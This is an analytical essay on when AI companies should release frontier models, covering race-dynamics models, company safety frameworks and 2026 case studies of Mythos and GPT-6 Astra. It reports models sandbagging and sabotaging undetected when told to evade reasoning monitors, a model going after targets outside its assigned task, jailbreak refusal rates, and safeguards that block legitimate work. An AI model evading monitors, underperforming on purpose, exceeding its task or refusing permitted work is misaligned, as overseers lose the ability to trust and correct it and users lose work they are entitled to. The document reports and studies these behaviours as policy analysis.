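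Users may also not know they are part of an experiment. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". A similar dispute followed a 2014 study in which Facebook changed the emotional tone of users' news feeds. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) says the researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, while critics wanted users to be given the clear explanation that academic studies require.

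The objection is weaker when a company offers an improved product and people choose to use it, since nobody can list every fault in advance. Clearly labelled trials for volunteers would answer much of the objection. But people who never use the model won't have consented, so the more a fault could hurt them, the less a company should rely on finding it through use.

Learning from a release also takes time, and competition can leave companies with less of it. If a company needs six months to study how a model affects its users but releases a new model every two months, it will have released two more before it has the answer. Alexander reported that the safety researchers he had spoken to were already fully occupied with existing models. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI has called for the leading companies to share safety principles and find ways to reduce the pressure to race.

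Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to how the company used its own past to support the argument. In a 2025 post, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to outdated beliefs about sudden leaps in AI. Brundage, who had been involved in that decision, said that those beliefs played no part in it and that the gradual release was an early case of iterative deployment. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, evidence that the release rule does not require.

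### Whether past fears justified caution

A main reason for holding models back has been the fear that they would help amateurs make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of that fear in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models, running without misuse classifiers, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

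| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core sequence. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

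The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it appears from the headline numbers. So few people finished the sequence that the result is compatible with AI cutting participants' chances of finishing to a quarter or multiplying them by 2.6. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through almost every stage of the work.

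The result counts against predictions that mid-2025 models would transform what a novice could do in a laboratory. It doesn't apply to experts or to the much stronger models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. It also doesn't cover hacking, where attackers were already using Claude against real organisations by September 2025.

The trial's results also came too late to show that earlier caution was a mistake. Anthropic spent almost a week on extra biological tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a year before the results came out. If that week cost the public $100 million, which is probably too high, and a man-made epidemic would cost $1 trillion, the tests were worthwhile as long as they had more than a one in 10,000 chance of preventing an epidemic. A trial with 153 participants is too small to determine whether the chance was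 that high. A six-month delay over the same fear would have been much harder to justify, because the chance would have had to be about 26 times as high.

### Unequal access

A limited release reduces the total benefit lost by waiting, but most people still go without the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked who benefits most when a few already dominant companies get the best models, and whether talk of danger was hiding a shortage of computing power.

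Some of the partners' gains don't benefit society as a whole. If a bank uses a restricted model to win customers from a smaller rival that can't get it, the rival's loss offsets much of the benefit. But if a software company uses the model to repair a program that millions of people run, those people benefit too. The case for early access is therefore much stronger for companies that maintain widely used software than for companies that are just large.

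Outsiders can check this only if they know who the partners are. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities, including the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure, but it declined to name the organisations, Fortune reported. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes the concern that a staged release also makes it harder for independent researchers to evaluate a model properly.

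The length of the restricted stage also matters. OpenAI planned to open Astra to paying subscribers within days of giving it to selected organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days of early access is unlikely to change who wins a market, but several months might.

### Safeguards that block legitimate work

A company can release a model on time and still withhold some of its benefit by making it too cautious. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks that seemed unrelated to security. It expected the safeguards to disrupt more work at launch than it intended them to in the long run.

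These interruptions can cost more than a hold because they have no fixed end. Suppose every AI tool wrongly blocked 1% of the value American consumers get from it. The loss would be about $35 million a week, or $1.8 billion over a year, as much as a ten-week hold on a model that would add 5% to that value. The real loss would be smaller if people could rephrase a request or use another model, and larger if the safeguards mostly stopped security staff from repairing dangerous flaws.

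OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not report how much legitimate work the safeguards blocked, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from identifying forbidden requests more accurately and how much from refusing more requests of every kind. A company could run its safeguards on a sample of ordinary requests before release and publish the share they block.

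## What a rival's release justifies

The release rule does not account for rivals' releases. A company that holds a finished model for twelve weeks may see two rivals release theirs. It can then argue that its own model no longer adds any danger, or that it will lose its place in the market if it keeps waiting. These arguments need different evidence because the first is about harm to the public and the second is about the company's position.

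### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety rival teams would give up to win a race to build the first very powerful AI. Companies deciding when to release a model face some of the same pressures.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − h, where h is its hostility to its rivals. A rival's success is therefore as good as the team's own when h is 0 and as bad as a disaster when h is 1.

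Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose first that n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × h to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

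s = µ / (h × n)

or at total safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, because each team gains as much as before from a cut but suffers the extra risk half as often.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/h, again up to a maximum of 1. The runner-up would then have to take so much risk to overtake that it would rather let the leader win. If h is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's safety level is 30%, and the race ends in disaster 70% of the time.

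The table applies their formulas to a case where µ is 2, so that capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, h = 1 | 5 teams, h = 1 | 2 teams, h = 0.5 | 5 teams, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

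Knowledge raises the risk because teams gamble when they know they are weak, and leaders cut their precautions when they know the race is close. But when µ and hostility are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. When each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, extra teams make the race safer, since only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

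### How well the race model fits releases

Precautions slow companies down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Companies also gain from being first, and each can see from public benchmarks roughly where it stands, so the bottom row of the table fits their situation best.

Other assumptions in the model fit AI companies badly. The model's race ends once one team wins, whereas AI companies race again every few weeks, and a company in second place can still earn billions. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a company in fifth place can release a dangerous product. The model's teams also choose only once, and no law restrains them. Armstrong and colleagues note that agreements could move teams away from the equilibrium.

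The model's most important assumption is that every team loses everything in a disaster, so even a ruthless team has some reason to be careful. A company that releases a faulty AI system may bear only a small part of the harm, which makes cutting corners more tempting than it is in the model. But most faults are much less serious than a disaster, and the company can often fix them. The model's percentages therefore don't apply to real releases, though a close race probably does make the leader less careful.

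The result about information complicates the case for companies disclosing more. METR's November report showed rivals roughly how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones, and the race model suggests that such news makes rivals hurry. But the model covers only information about capability. A company that can confirm its rival is waiting has less reason to rush, so publishing test dates and safeguards is probably less risky than publishing internal benchmark scores.

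### When the danger is already on the market

If a rival already offers a model that gives usable help with cyberattacks, a second company with an equally capable model may argue that releasing its own changes nothing. In the release rule, this argument reduces L, because attackers would do the same damage with the rival's model if the second company waited. Anthropic defended Fable 5 this way when it found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws.

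The argument from a rival's release holds if anyone who wants the ability can get it from the rival just as cheaply and easily, with no stronger safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the rival's model. An open-weight model comes closest to meeting these conditions. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A skilled attacker who can run GLM-5.3 would gain little help in exploiting such flaws from a second model of the same strength.

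But the argument fails for harms that people don't go looking for. An attacker will search for whichever model helps most, while a lonely teenager talks to the chatbot that is already on his phone. If a rival's flattering chatbot has a million users and a company gives an equally flattering one to 500 million, the company's release could do 500 times as much harm.

Ease of use matters even among people who are actively seeking a harmful capability. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to write damaging software, but only 20 of them can set up an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. An app then offers the same help to anyone who can type a request, and its safeguards stop 90% of the other 980. The app helps 98 more people, so the total rises from 20 to 118, almost six times as many, even though the open-weight model was already available.

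Hosted models can also differ in how often they refuse. If a rival's safeguards let through 5% of dangerous requests and the new model's let through 40%, attackers will switch to the new model. A new model with equally good safeguards can still add some risk, because attackers can try both. If each model has an independent 5% chance of answering a dangerous request, an attacker gets help with 9.75% of his requests by trying two models and about 23% by trying five. If all five fail on the same requests, the share stays at 5%.

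The result also depends on which tools count as already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thinks safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". If those tools include last month's models, the danger can grow a lot even if each company adds only a little. Suppose ten releases each make an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the release before. Each company can truthfully say it added little, but by the tenth release the chance of success is 2.6 times what it was at the start.

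Even when the argument is sound, it is a poor reason to hurry. A rival's equally good model also reduces B, since B counts only what the new model adds to the best one available. If the rival's release cuts both the avoidable harm and the weekly loss from waiting to a tenth, the company in the worked example should still wait twelve weeks. But the company is under more pressure to release because its customers can now leave, even though the public needs its model less.

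### What the companies' own rules allow

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks both address competition from rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes when the company may lower its safeguards, while the appendix on competitors in Anthropic's February 2026 policy describes when Anthropic will delay.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its relevant rivals can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk |
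| Response | OpenAI may lower its safeguards for that type of risk | Anthropic will delay development and release as needed to contain the risk or match its rivals |
| Limit | It must "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer" | With a clear lead, the delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |

Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the change publicly, and share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a shorter version in OpenAI's announcement, "we may adjust our requirements". That line sounds more permissive than the framework, but OpenAI listed most of the conditions immediately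 after it.

Two companies that both followed this rule couldn't lead each other to keep weakening their safeguards, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. A third company with weak safeguards could still lead both to weaken theirs. If that company published open weights, being "more protective" would require very little, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. OpenAI would then have to rely on its other condition, that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

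OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. Its framework lists "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' dangerous models and the safeguards on them, among the factors its internal safety group considers when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to say so publicly when that factor changes the result. It is stricter about capability. The "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's recent release can't keep a dangerous model below the threshold.

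Anthropic's commitments don't cover the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. They also apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic explains that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research. In February it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

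That reasoning is stronger for training than for release. A company that stops training falls behind, and its safety researchers will eventually be studying outdated models. If it only delays the general release of a finished model, its researchers can still study that model. The company loses revenue, which may limit its later research, but losing a few weeks' sales is a much smaller setback than missing a generation of models.

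In April Anthropic made clear that it might pause even when none of these commitments required it. The July version of its policy requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve a risk report if comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to go ahead. The release pause of November 2026 probably went beyond what the policy required, since Anthropic's rivals were close behind. But Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written and human-reviewed Swedish article, repeats a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy that month. If that part was the threshold for automated research, the commitments about rivals may now apply.

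OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. On 1 September it was still judging Astra by the existing one, linking to its April 2025 announcement, and it doesn't appear to have published a replacement by the end of November.

### Do rivals move each other's launch dates?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026. Freedom Bunker reported that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026, minutes after Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

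Chance alone can produce launches this close together. Suppose a company has three rivals, and each releases a model at random times, on average every eight weeks. The period from three days before the company's launch to three days after it covers seven days. The expected number of rival launches in that period is 3 × 7/56, or 0.375, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.375), or about 31%. The chance of a rival launching on the same day is about 5%. If four companies release at this rate, about two same-day pairs should occur by chance every three years.

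Two same-day launches by the same two companies in one year are better evidence. At the eight-week rate, any two companies should launch on the same day by chance only about once in nine years. But if both release every five weeks and only on working days, it should happen about once every two and a half years. People also notice the coincidences and forget the launches with no rival release that week. A fairer test would compare the share of all launches over several years that fell near a rival's launch with the share expected by chance.

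Even if a company deliberately timed its release to coincide with a rival's, that doesn't show it rushed. Google had announced the date of its conference about two months ahead, so OpenAI could have chosen 13 May on purpose, but it might have either brought GPT-4o forward or held it back. The lawsuits over GPT-4o allege that OpenAI brought it forward. When two launches come minutes apart, at least one company probably had everything ready and picked its moment. That might move a release by hours or days, too little to make much difference to the testing.

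OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 is stronger evidence that companies react to each other. Google had released Gemini 3 on 18 November. About two weeks later, Altman told his staff in a memo to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran its products, acknowledged that the extra effort had helped but denied that it was the reason for releasing the model that week. The memo shows that a rival's model changed OpenAI's priorities. Showing that Gemini 3 also shortened OpenAI's testing would require a plan dated before 18 November and a list of tests that OpenAI then dropped.

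### What a delay costs in position

A model that takes first place keeps it for a median of seven weeks, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies usually stay within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds 6 to 12 months.

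A careful hold is long compared with these gaps. A company that held a leading model for twelve weeks, as in the worked example, would typically release it five weeks after a rival had overtaken it. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. That would also take up much of a lead of a few months, though every American company would have to wait just as long.

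However, a company that spends a few weeks in second place would probably lose few consumers, because most seem to get about as much value from one leading chatbot as from another. Programmers and companies that always buy the strongest model are more likely to switch. Holding back a release also does little to slow the company's research, whereas postponing pretraining, as Anthropic did in November, delays the next model.

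Estimates of how far Chinese labs trail are harder to reconcile. According to Freedom Bunker, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index in November, two months after Astra's release. The estimates may differ partly because they count from different dates. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, a delay that Amodei thinks lost it much of its lead. In October, Anthropic described GLM-5.3 as nearly equal to these models at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model, but only four months after general release. Eight months agrees with Amodei's range, and four months with Epoch's.

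These gaps also limit how much good a hold can do. If a company withholds a model so that defenders can repair their software, the extra time ends when someone else releases a model with the same ability. If open-weight models are four months behind, a three-month hold could be very useful to defenders. By the tenth month, the hold would mostly protect people from faults in the company's own model, which may still be worthwhile but needs a separate justification.

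### Does restraint spread?

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and started a rush of competing products. After explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4.

Anthropic's hold may have delayed the rush by some months, but it didn't stop OpenAI from starting it. The hold couldn't set an example at the time because the public didn't know about it. Anthropic bore most of the commercial loss, and by the time it explained the decision, ChatGPT had become the best-known chatbot.

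Amodei now describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company raises the standard for everyone by showing that responsible development is possible. According to Constantin, Amodei told a critic in October 2026 that this works only if the company is at the frontier. That condition limits how much restraint the strategy can justify, because each damaging delay also weakens the position that is supposed to make the company's example influential.

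Labs do seem to copy one another's restraint when it is easy to adopt. Footnotes in OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* acknowledge that two of the company's new safety reports parallel Anthropic's policy, and credit Meta's framework for some of the criteria OpenAI uses to choose which risks to track. In September 2026, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators within days of its announcement. Anthropic's policy commits it to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay a release to do so.

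There is less evidence that delays spread. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two weeks after Amodei's September essay, but it attributed the decision to the model's failure to stay within users' limits. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered the essay by telling companies to police themselves. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so the essay evidently didn't stop it from releasing models quickly.

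Google's four releases are weaker evidence of indifference than they seem. Amodei had asked for a slower pace of development, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two stronger models on 9 November. Its head of product management for research told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." The number of releases also doesn't show how long Google tested each one. All four came before 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it had paused general releases, so Google can't have been ignoring that announcement.

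In the race model, restraint by the runner-up helps because it increases the leader's margin, and the leader spends the whole gain on safety because it would lose everything in a disaster. A real company that expects to bear little of the harm might instead use the extra margin to win customers. Anthropic's November pause is a better test of which response is more common than the 2022 hold, because rivals know about the pause and the reason for it. But by the start of December, they had had only a few days to respond.

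## Three decisions of 2026 judged step by step

In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos models from the public for about four months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after warning that it might be dangerous, then cancelled the next version. For each of these three decisions, this section establishes the dates and then examines the testing, the company's rules, the harm, the downsides of waiting and the rivals.

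### Claude Mythos, February to June

According to Constantin, Amodei says that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and repair flaws in important software. It added about 150 organisations on 2 June. Fable 5, a public model of the same class, followed on 9 June. Anthropic therefore kept this class of model from the public for about four months, with limited access for partners during the last nine weeks.

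Anthropic already knew that Mythos was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to be dangerous in the wrong hands, whereas the company in the worked example keeps testing in case its model has a fault. Anthropic wrote in its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Waiting could reduce the harm by giving Anthropic time to build better safeguards and defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

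Some of the evidence for the danger came from outside the company. According to Anthropic, the UK's AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated multi-step attacks. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's result is the stronger evidence, since Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

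The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He may be partly right, because Anthropic acknowledged that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of them. But Anthropic claimed that Mythos was better at finding the most sophisticated flaws and at exploiting them, and AISI's ranges test whether a model can complete an attack.

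### How much Project Glasswing repaired

In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic didn't report how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired, but it said that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had put over five times as many patches as usual into its latest release, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

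More is known about open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, so nine weeks was enough time to patch a typical one. But maintainers had too many reports to handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

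Later counts include flaws that other Claude models found. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of totals and a separate ledger of individual findings, and the two give different counts of the flaws maintainers have fixed. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck noticed the mismatch in September. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, he suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that nobody had checked it properly (Garrity, 2026).

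| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | At least 75 | 421 | 629 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity used the ledger to conclude that repairs had almost stopped, with only 15 new fixes in two months. The dashboard shows 208 over the same period. He also compared the fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, although Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of them to maintainers, who can't be expected to fix flaws they haven't been told about. On the dashboard's count, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, compared with Garrity's 0.6%. Thousands of reported flaws still had no known patch.

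The danger is also smaller than the number of reports suggests. Security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, analysed 34 reports and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). In Garrity's September analysis of flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If Glasswing's partners relied on Claude's ratings, their total of 10,000 serious flaws is probably too high as well.

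Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws he could credit to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had overstated the danger. But attacks would also be rare if defenders had repaired the flaws in time, so the low number is compatible with a successful hold.

Even thorough repairs leave many flaws behind. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November, months after Mozilla's 271 repairs, OpenAI said its researchers had used another model to find 81 more high-severity flaws in Firefox. Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but four months was too little time to secure the world's software.

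### Caution, marketing or a shortage of chips

Anthropic may have had other reasons for the hold. Garrity wrote that the lack of evidence at the launch had made him wonder whether Glasswing was mainly a marketing campaign. It was good publicity, but a company can profit from publicising a real danger, and AISI's result makes this danger hard to dismiss. In April, Zvi Mowshowitz supported the hold in *Claude Mythos*, though he admitted that he was taking Anthropic's word for the model's abilities. He reasoned that a false claim would quickly backfire because the largest technology and security companies were taking part. That argument has held up fairly well for the model's hacking ability, but less well for the number of serious flaws.

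A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out. Serving 50 partners takes far fewer chips than serving the public, and companies such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase would be attractive customers in any case. But Anthropic spent some of its computing power on scanning other people's open-source code, and its June expansion included power, water and healthcare organisations. Those choices fit a security programme better than an attempt to ration access to the best customers. A shortage could still have lengthened a hold that Anthropic began for safety reasons. Its capacity plans for those months would help settle the question.

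The end of the hold is harder to explain than the start. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, that it had "yet to develop" the safeguards it needed for a general release, but it released Fable 5 seven days later. It may have finished the safeguards that week, or the statement may have referred to a less restricted model. But according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, Anthropic was already planning in late May to release Mythos "in the coming weeks", so it had at least a rough date in mind before the safeguards were ready. The bypass that led the government to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 exposed a weakness within days, though probably a minor one if weaker models could do the same work.

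Nine weeks was also short by the security industry's standards. Researchers normally wait up to 90 days before they publish a new flaw, to allow time to fix it. A flaw that a partner found on 7 April would have reached that limit on 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5 came out. Fable's safeguards made this less of a problem, because they were supposed to stop the public from using the model to find and exploit such flaws.

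No published rule set the length of the hold. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to halt, so as far as outsiders can tell, it held Mythos back by choice. It published a system card in April, two months before the general release, which gave critics time to examine its reasoning.

Suppose a Mythos-class model was worth 5% more to Claude's American users than the model they already had. By the earlier estimate of $33 million a week, the nine weeks of limited release cost them about $300 million. Businesses and users abroad also lost something, though the partners recovered part of the benefit. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. If such an attack cost each person $3 on average, the total would be $300 million, so limiting the release was worthwhile if it prevented one. It was also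 worthwhile if it had a one-in-ten chance of preventing an attack that would have cost each person $30.

A much longer hold would have been harder to justify. In June Anthropic expected many rivals to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Four months later, by Anthropic's account, GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws. After that, keeping Mythos from the public would have done little to stop a skilled attacker. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of its lead. That was a real sacrifice for the company, but customers who could switch to an equally good rival lost much less.

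Unauthorised users also reportedly gained access to Mythos around the launch. A limited release doesn't protect against attackers who get access anyway, so holding the model back was less useful if any of them had hostile aims.

On balance, Anthropic was right to hold Mythos back, and June was a reasonable time to end the hold. Confidence in this verdict is moderate, but higher for the nine weeks of limited release than for the two months before them, because Anthropic has explained much less about what it did in February and March. The verdict would change if internal records showed that adequate safeguards were ready by April and that the company was waiting for chips instead.

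### GPT-6 Astra, August and September

OpenAI disclosed the danger of GPT-6 Astra quickly. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. A model is Critical under OpenAI's framework if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

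OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) cited both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began the release on 3 September. It had been preparing for a Critical rating for almost four weeks, which makes the two-day gap less reckless than it sounds.

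OpenAI's tests of Astra's ability were good enough to support the rating. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser.

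OpenAI said such a model could do severe harm if attackers misused it or if it took harmful actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's safeguards dealt with misuse more convincingly than with unauthorised actions.

Only a small group of testers got Astra's most advanced hacking functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). For everyone else, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more hacking requests, especially from accounts that looked risky, and added programs that monitor for abuse across several conversations. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, so the protection also depends on the monitoring programs. OpenAI's launch announcements give no comparable success rate for these programs.

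OpenAI remained careful with the most dangerous functions. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers. CNA reports that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, including 588 previously unknown flaws. OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings along with proposed patches. If the patches are good, they should help with the bottleneck that slowed Glasswing.

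The evidence on unauthorised actions is mixed. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and added tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI had just worked on preventing this kind of failure, so a different scenario would be a harder test. Astra did worse than earlier OpenAI models in one such test, AISI's supply-chain simulations.

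OpenAI also relied on monitors that read Astra's written reasoning and stop suspicious actions. It extended this monitoring to every outside use in which Astra operates software tools. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. Somewhat reassuringly, OpenAI has seen this mainly when it told the model to hide. Even so, OpenAI was relying more on monitors that had become less reliable.

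There is no clear sign that OpenAI broke its own rules, which leave the final judgment to its leadership. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting its framework because its models were outgrowing it. Following rules that OpenAI itself considers out of date is weak evidence that the release was safe.

AISI published its findings 25 days after the release began. If Astra was worth 1% more to American consumers than the best alternative, waiting for the findings would have cost those consumers about $125 million. The 1% figure may be too high for ordinary users, who already had Claude Fable 5.1, but programmers stood to lose more from a delay.

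OpenAI could also have released Astra for conversation and supervised work on 3 September and withheld its use for long, unattended tasks until AISI had finished. That would have preserved much of the benefit while delaying the use most likely to lead to unauthorised actions. OpenAI was already restricting hacking in a similar way.

Astra had been on sale for about three months by early December, too short a time to judge it by the harm it has done. OpenAI reports a rise in attempts to misuse AI, but mostly only OpenAI can see which attempts involved Astra.

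The release date was defensible for most uses and probably a few weeks too early for unattended work with software tools. Confidence in this judgement is low because the OpenAI and AISI tests differ and neither measures how often the live monitors stop a real unauthorised action. The judgement also depends on what AISI had told OpenAI before 3 September. If OpenAI knew the result and had fixed the problem, it had little reason to wait, but if it knew and released the model unchanged, the case that the release was too early would be much stronger.

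### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled in September

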